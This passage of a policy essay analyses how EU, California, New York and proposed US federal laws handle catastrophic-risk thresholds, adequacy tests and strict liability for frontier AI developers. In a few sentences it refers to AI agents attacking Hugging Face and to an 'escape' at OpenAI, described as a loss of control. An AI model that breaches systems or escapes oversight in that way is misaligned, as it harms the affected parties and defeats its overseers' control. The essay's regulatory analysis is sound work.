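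A stronger reply is that a duty to reduce risk constrains a company more than a number does. A developer might find that its new model could help someone cause 300 casualties, enough for a catastrophe under California's figure, even though the model is below every threshold in its own framework. Under SB 53, the developer may be able to disclose this and release the model anyway. Under Article 55, it must act to reduce the risk, and if it has signed the Code, it can't go ahead until it can justify the remaining risk.

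A statutory figure also removes less uncertainty than it seems to. The two developers in the earlier worked example used the same figure, and their estimates still differed by a factor of 90.

This reply is persuasive about which law constrains providers more, but it doesn't address the complaint about uncertainty. METR (2025) published an example safety framework drawn mainly from the Code, and cautioned that it did not believe the document "reduces risks to acceptable levels". A provider could follow the Code's structure closely and still accept too much risk. The AI Office would then have to explain how much risk is too much, with little guidance in the text.

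The EU could reduce the uncertainty without giving up the duty. The Code is to be read in line with any guidance from the AI Office, so the Office could announce that it will always treat a material risk of more than 50 deaths in one incident as systemic. Harms to rights and smaller repeated harms would stay open to judgement. But providers might then treat 50 as a minimum, as they can in California.

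### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their providers. Its first known use of these powers was a set of formal requests for information. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) dates the requests to 24 August, while *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (Mondaq) gives 29 August. Mätzler's date may be more reliable because his firm represents providers.

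One group of requests concerned the security of models, independent outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The Commission hasn't named the recipients, but Mondaq reports that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. Another group, about copyright and training data, went to more than 30 companies. According to Mätzler, providers of models with systemic risk also received questions about Article 55.

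Mondaq's account doesn't mention risk tiers. The AI Office could easily ask about them under Article 55, since a provider can't show that it has mitigated a risk without explaining what level of risk it considers acceptable. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. But a request for information doesn't determine how high a tier may be, and the AI Office doesn't approve or reject a provider's chosen threshold in any of these steps.

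Incident reports under the Code don't depend on tiers or on large numbers of casualties. A signatory must report a death within ten days of learning that its model was involved, and a serious cybersecurity breach within five. OpenAI had signed the Code, and its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July very probably counted as a serious breach. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the breach from a company blog post. His complaint suggests that OpenAI filed no report before its public announcement, but doesn't show whether it filed one within the five days.

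The AI Office has been adding expertise it would need to challenge a provider's tiers. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports that the office appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as lead scientific adviser, and that a panel of 60 independent experts has begun to meet. The office also opened a channel for whistleblowers, who may be the first to notice that a tier is set too high to be reached.

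The AI Office's staff is still small for the job. A Commission official told Soares in July that the office had 145 people, of whom 38 worked on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which had called for early use of the new powers, said the office should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. She expected the first three to six months to shape enforcement for years.

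## Proposals to add a test of adequacy

The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, would have barred a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm (at least 100 casualties or $1 billion in damage). Under that rule, a capability threshold that never triggered would have had almost no legal value.

In a rule of that kind, the harm definition determines which outcomes matter and the word "unreasonable" limits how likely they may be, whatever capability threshold the developer has chosen. Suppose a model could help someone kill 300 people, and its developer takes extra steps only for models that could help kill 10,000. Under SB 53, much depends on whether the developer described that threshold honestly. Under the original RAISE Act, a court would have had to decide whether releasing the model created an unreasonable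 risk of 300 deaths. The developer could have offered its threshold as evidence of careful thought, but the court could have found the threshold unreasonable.

SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, contained a similar ban and would also have required a yearly independent audit of compliance.

New York removed its ban in the amendment of March 2026. Morrison Foerster says the amendment's purpose was to align New York's law with California's. That explains the removal only in part, since New York could have adopted California's definition of catastrophic risk and kept the ban. But the ban was probably the largest difference between the two states' rules, and a developer would have had to satisfy the stricter set.

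### The definition in the FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, would bring back a test of adequacy but not a ban. It keeps California's single-incident rule and its figures of more than 50 people and more than $1 billion. Like the state laws, it doesn't count a fall in the value of equity as property damage.

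For the weapons route, the federal bill requires "assistance that is not publicly available" instead of the "expert-level" help SB 53 requires, and it adds cyber weapons to the list.

Adding cyber weapons could close a gap in the state laws. California's autonomous crime route probably excludes a cyberattack that a criminal directs throughout, but the federal weapons route has no condition about supervision. Such an attack could qualify under the federal bill if the model wrote the malicious software and that software counts as a "cyber weapon", a term the bill doesn't define.

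The words "not publicly available" may create a new gap. Suppose a rival releases a model that anyone can download and that explains how to make a nerve agent. A developer whose own model gives the same explanation could argue that the help is now publicly available and no longer counts. SB 53 offers little support for this argument, because its exclusion for public information does not cover information available only from a foundation model. The federal bill contains the same exclusion, and a court might reject a reading of the weapons route that made the exclusion's wording pointless. Still, the drafters could have avoided the doubt by using the same words in both places.

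The bill also widens incident reporting. A loss of control would be a critical safety incident even if nobody was hurt, and the developer would have 72 hours to report it. OpenAI would very probably have had to report the Hugging Face breach under this rule.

### Weighing benefits against catastrophic risk

The FRONTIER Act treats a developer's mitigation as acceptable if it is adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk". The comparison must account for the probability and size of both the benefits and the risk.

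Suppose a developer expects its new model to produce benefits worth $5 billion a year, mostly through faster software development and drug research. To compare deaths with money, an assessor values each life at $13 million, close to the figure US transport regulators have used. The bill doesn't require this conversion, but a common measure makes the comparison easier to follow. The other numbers are invented, and each row covers one danger on its own.

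| Danger | Chance per year | Deaths if it happens | Expected cost per year | Do the benefits outweigh it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical attack | 1 in 100 | 300 | $39 million | Yes |
| Epidemic, lower estimate | 1 in 100,000 | 10 million | $1.3 billion | Yes |
| Epidemic, higher estimate | 1 in 10,000 | 10 million | $13 billion | No |
| Twenty unconnected poisonings | Certain | 40 each, 800 in all | $10.4 billion, none of it counted | Yes |

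The model passes easily on the chemical attack, and would pass even if the attack were certain to happen every year, because 300 deaths at $13 million each come to $3.9 billion. Few people would then call the model acceptable, but literally weighing total benefits against total risk makes it acceptable whenever the benefits are large enough.

The test has the same weakness when a safeguard is cheap. If a filter costing $10 million a year cut the chance of the chemical attack from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, it would prevent 2.7 expected deaths a year, a benefit worth about $35 million. The filter is plainly worth buying, but the test doesn't clearly require it, because the benefits already outweigh the risk without it.

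For the epidemic, a tenfold change in the probability would change the result, and Righetti's range for a similar probability was much wider than tenfold. A cautious assessor could cite the word "ensure" and argue that a developer hasn't met that standard if a plausible estimate puts the cost above the benefits, while a less cautious one would use the central estimate and approve the model.

The poisonings cost more than twice as much as the model is worth, but they are excluded because the bill weighs benefits only against *catastrophic* risk and no single poisoning reaches the statutory figure. Benefits have no minimum size, so a million people who each save $20 add $20 million to the model's benefits. In this kind of law, the harm definition excludes costs that fall below the statutory figure, and a high figure makes a model look safer than it is.

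Assessors could also disagree about how to count the benefits. If a rival's model already provides $4.8 billion of the $5 billion, the new model adds only $200 million, which is less than the cost of the epidemic even on the lower estimate. The developer would reply that its model adds little risk either, if the rival's is just as dangerous. The bill doesn't specify whether to measure benefits and risks in total or against what already exists, or whether the developer's own revenue counts as a benefit.

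### How the bill would treat a threshold that never triggers

Scrutiny of a developer's thresholds would depend mostly on the developer's size, which the FRONTIER Act measures by revenue and AI spending over the preceding 36 months.

| Developer | Size | Who would review its thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Training above 10^26 operations, with no minimum revenue | Nobody, as it needs no framework |
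| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | A yearly auditor, who checks whether the developer followed its framework |
| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | The yearly auditor, and a licensed assessor who judges whether the framework is adequate |

A threshold that never triggers would pass the yearly audit as long as the developer had run the tests it promised. The framework must also describe how a third party assesses the risk that a model will exceed the thresholds. For a threshold that never triggers, an accurate assessment would find almost no such risk, which could reassure a reader who didn't know why the risk was so low.

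The minimum rules for frameworks might do more. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to issue them, and they would have to address every topic in the bill's list, including the developer's thresholds. The Under Secretary could require at least one threshold no higher than the ability needed to cause the statutory harm, which would prevent developers from setting every threshold too high for a potentially dangerous model to reach. But the rules would also "address" thresholds if they required only a clear description of them.

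It is also uncertain whether these rules could be enforced. The bill's penalty of up to $1 million per day applies to violations of section 4, which contains the duty to have a framework, but the minimum rules come from section 3. A court would probably read the two sections together, since it would be odd to set minimum requirements that nobody could enforce, but the bill should link them explicitly.

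The licensed assessor is the main new check. It must report to the Under Secretary and the developer at least every six months on whether the framework, monitoring and safeguards achieve acceptable mitigation, and recommend corrections if they don't. If a developer set a threshold that no model would ever reach, and the assessor found that a model far below it could help with a large chemical attack, the assessor ought to identify the threshold as a weakness. Whether it also found the mitigation unacceptable would depend on the weighing test, which a very useful model might pass.

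If the finding was unfavourable, the developer would have 14 days to describe what it intended to do. The assessor would then have a week to give an opinion on whether that was enough. The developer would also have to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the assessment.

The bill doesn't clearly require the developer to fix anything. Its penalties for very large developers cover matters such as failing to hire an assessor, refusing access, not responding or hiding the report, but not failing the adequacy test. A developer could apparently reply that it would change nothing and publish the unfavourable assessment without owing a penalty. The bill mentions "corrective action obligations" and directs the Under Secretary to make rules about when corrective action is mandatory, so regulations might supply the missing duty. Without them, the test would work mainly by embarrassing the developer,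 as SB 53 does, although an independent assessor's finding would be more embarrassing than the developer's own description.

Assessors have a reason not to approve a useless threshold. The Under Secretary must revoke an assessor's licence if models it verified fail to achieve acceptable mitigation, unless the assessor had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer did not make. But the bill protects licensed assessors from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, so an assessor that failed to foresee one would have very little to lose financially beyond its licence.

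Under the emergency power, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", regardless of the developer's thresholds. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90, and the Secretary could renew a final order after making a new finding. A company that defied an order could owe $10 million a day. The assessor would have 72 hours to alert the Secretary after finding such a risk, but most developers would not have an assessor.

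The scope of the Secretary's emergency power to suspend models is unclear because the bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is already a foreseeable and material *chance* of harm. Under a literal reading, a model that could help with a chemical attack presents that risk today, so the Secretary could suspend it at once even if nobody is planning an attack. A developer would argue that "imminent" must mean the harm itself is close. Judges would probably favour the developer's reading, since an emergency power covering every model with a material risk would make the ordinary rules largely redundant.

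For a developer in the middle group, the bill might reduce the legal risk of setting a threshold that never triggers. SB 53's false-statement rule covers any statement a developer makes about catastrophic risk, but the federal rule covers only knowing misstatements in the report that accompanies a new model. A developer that misled readers in its framework, but not in that report, wouldn't break the federal rule.

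### California's November recommendations

California's recommendations of 18 November 2026 would also take part of the decision about adequacy away from developers. The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies, and independent testers would examine models throughout training, development and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

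The recommendations listed in the announcement don't change the figures of 50 people and $1 billion, but a state standard could specify how far a developer's thresholds may be from the statutory harm. The list also doesn't revive SB 1047's ban on unreasonable risk, although CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) notes that the September order behind the recommendations took up several other ideas from the bill, which Newsom vetoed.

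Some of the proposed powers would not depend on a casualty figure. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, relaying Anadolu Agency, reports that officials could halt a model on compelling evidence of either an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk that humans would lose control of it. The second ground would let the state act on an escape like the one at OpenAI in July without first estimating how many people it might hurt. The Governor's office also wants power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input. That practice is not among SB 53's three routes to catastrophe, so the cap would apply to a possible cause of catastrophe even before any risk met the statutory definition.

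None of these proposals is law. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026), and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to act quickly when he takes office in January.

### Strict liability instead of a test

Another proposal, the model bill in the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), would let frontier developers set any threshold they liked but make them strictly liable for catastrophic harm that their models caused. Victims wouldn't have to prove that the developer was careless or that the model had a defect. The developer would have no defence based on the threshold it had chosen, even if it was an excellent one.

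The proposal defines catastrophic harm as at least 100 deaths, at least 500 serious injuries, at least $1 billion in property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Unlike California's definition, it counts harm either per event or over any 12 months.

This definition is narrower than California's for a single attack but wider for a series. An attack that killed 60 people and seriously injured 200 would exceed California's figure several times over but fall short of both the institute's casualty figures. Ten attacks within a year that each killed 12 people would meet the institute's definition, with 120 deaths in total, but each would fall far short of California's figure. The twenty poisonings that are not counted in the federal weighing test would also qualify if they occurred within a year.

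Because deaths are totalled over 12 months, the families of the earliest victims might have to wait months to learn which rules governed their case. If the first attack killed 12 people, their families would at first have only the ordinary claims, such as negligence. If eight more attacks of the same size followed within the year, the death toll would reach 108 and the developer would presumably become strictly liable for all nine attacks. The proposal's six-year limit for bringing claims would give the families time to wait.

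Strict liability avoids the hardest part of an adequacy test, which is forecasting deaths. A court can more easily count them after the event, though it must still decide whether the model caused them. But compensation can't help the people who died, and a developer can't lose more than it owns. If an epidemic caused losses of a trillion dollars and the developer was worth $100 billion, it would have no financial reason to prevent the other $900 billion in losses. The proposal therefore works best for harms not far above the proposal's own figures.

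### Whether regulators should judge adequacy

Supporters of an adequacy test argue first that developers have a conflict of interest. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) quotes Becerra as promising that AI companies "do not get to grade their own safety". Transparency only partly solves this problem, because it depends on readers recognising a bad threshold and on the company caring when they do. A minimum standard would also help careful developers. Without one, a developer that sets a strict threshold and spends three months adding safeguards can lose customers to a rival with a lax threshold, whereas a common standard would delay both.

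One objection is that assessments would be expensive and could delay useful models. An assessor needs specialist staff, computing power and access to confidential systems. For the largest companies, the delay matters more than the money. Even if assessments cost $10 million a year, three years of them would come to 0.3% of the $10 billion in AI spending that puts a developer in the federal bill's top group. The same assessments would be a much heavier burden on a company that had only just reached the compute threshold, which is a good reason to limit the duty to the largest developers, as the bill does. However, that limit would exempt a smaller company with an equally dangerous model.

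A more serious objection is that nobody can yet validate a model of AI risk. If a law requires assessors to judge whether a risk is acceptable, they may give a confident answer based on a guess. Such a law may also discourage testing, because a developer that looks hard for dangerous abilities is more likely to find one and fail the assessment.

Officials and assessors may not have enough expertise either. The federal bill would give the Under Secretary six months to write rules for licensing assessors, and the Under Secretary would have to find every element of an applicant's plan adequate before granting a licence. Yet the bill appropriates no money for the office. It allows expert panels to advise on licences, but many of the people who best understand these models work for the companies that build them or depend on those companies for access. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate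 hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI laboratories, according to Jefferson Public Radio. California's experts suggested that the state consider assigning evaluations to auditors, so that a company couldn't choose a lenient one.

These objections count against a test that requires many fine distinctions, as the federal weighing test does, but much less against a rule aimed at extreme cases. An assessor may be unable to say exactly where a threshold should be. But if the developer's own tests show that a model far below the threshold can help novices make a nerve agent, the assessor doesn't need a validated risk model to see that the threshold is useless.

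Legislators could therefore start with a narrower rule than the FRONTIER Act, requiring each developer to set at least one threshold no higher than the capability level at which its own evidence shows a material risk of the statutory harm. A regulator could enforce this by comparing the developer's documents with one another. The developer would still decide what counts as material, and would have an incentive not to gather evidence unless the law also set minimum testing. But the rule would address thresholds that never trigger, and would take much less work than a full judgement of acceptable risk.

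### The bill's status and its effect on state laws

Congress had not enacted the FRONTIER Act by 4 December 2026, so the bill has no effect on the state laws. If it hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it lapses, and its sponsors would have to introduce it again.

If Congress passed the bill, states could no longer adopt or enforce laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, independent audits and assessments, and incident reporting. Those areas cover most of SB 53, the amended RAISE Act and the Illinois law, and a summary from the bill's sponsors lists all three laws among those it would displace. A state would have only a weak argument that the word "new" spares existing duties, because the bill forbids states to enforce such laws as well as to adopt them.

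The bill doesn't delay preemption, so it would begin on enactment, but large developers would have a year to publish a federal framework. During that year, California might be unable to enforce a developer's existing framework, and the developer wouldn't yet need a federal one. Incident reporting could also lapse for up to 180 days, until the Under Secretary set up a system to receive reports.

Some state powers would survive. The bill preserves generally applicable laws that don't target AI developers, so California could continue its case against OpenAI under the Unfair Competition Law. SB 53's whistleblower protection would probably remain too, since a ban on punishing employees isn't a duty to disclose, audit or report. The federal bill contains no whistleblower protection of its own.

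California's proposed independent testing and wider incident reporting would fall within the areas the bill preempts, but its emergency shutdown power might not. The bill's wording also doesn't cover a state ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, because such a ban isn't about disclosure, assessment or reporting. A developer would argue that the ban conflicted with the federal scheme as a whole, and a court might agree. If the court disagreed, Congress would have displaced states' current transparency laws but left New York free to restore the deployment ban it dropped.
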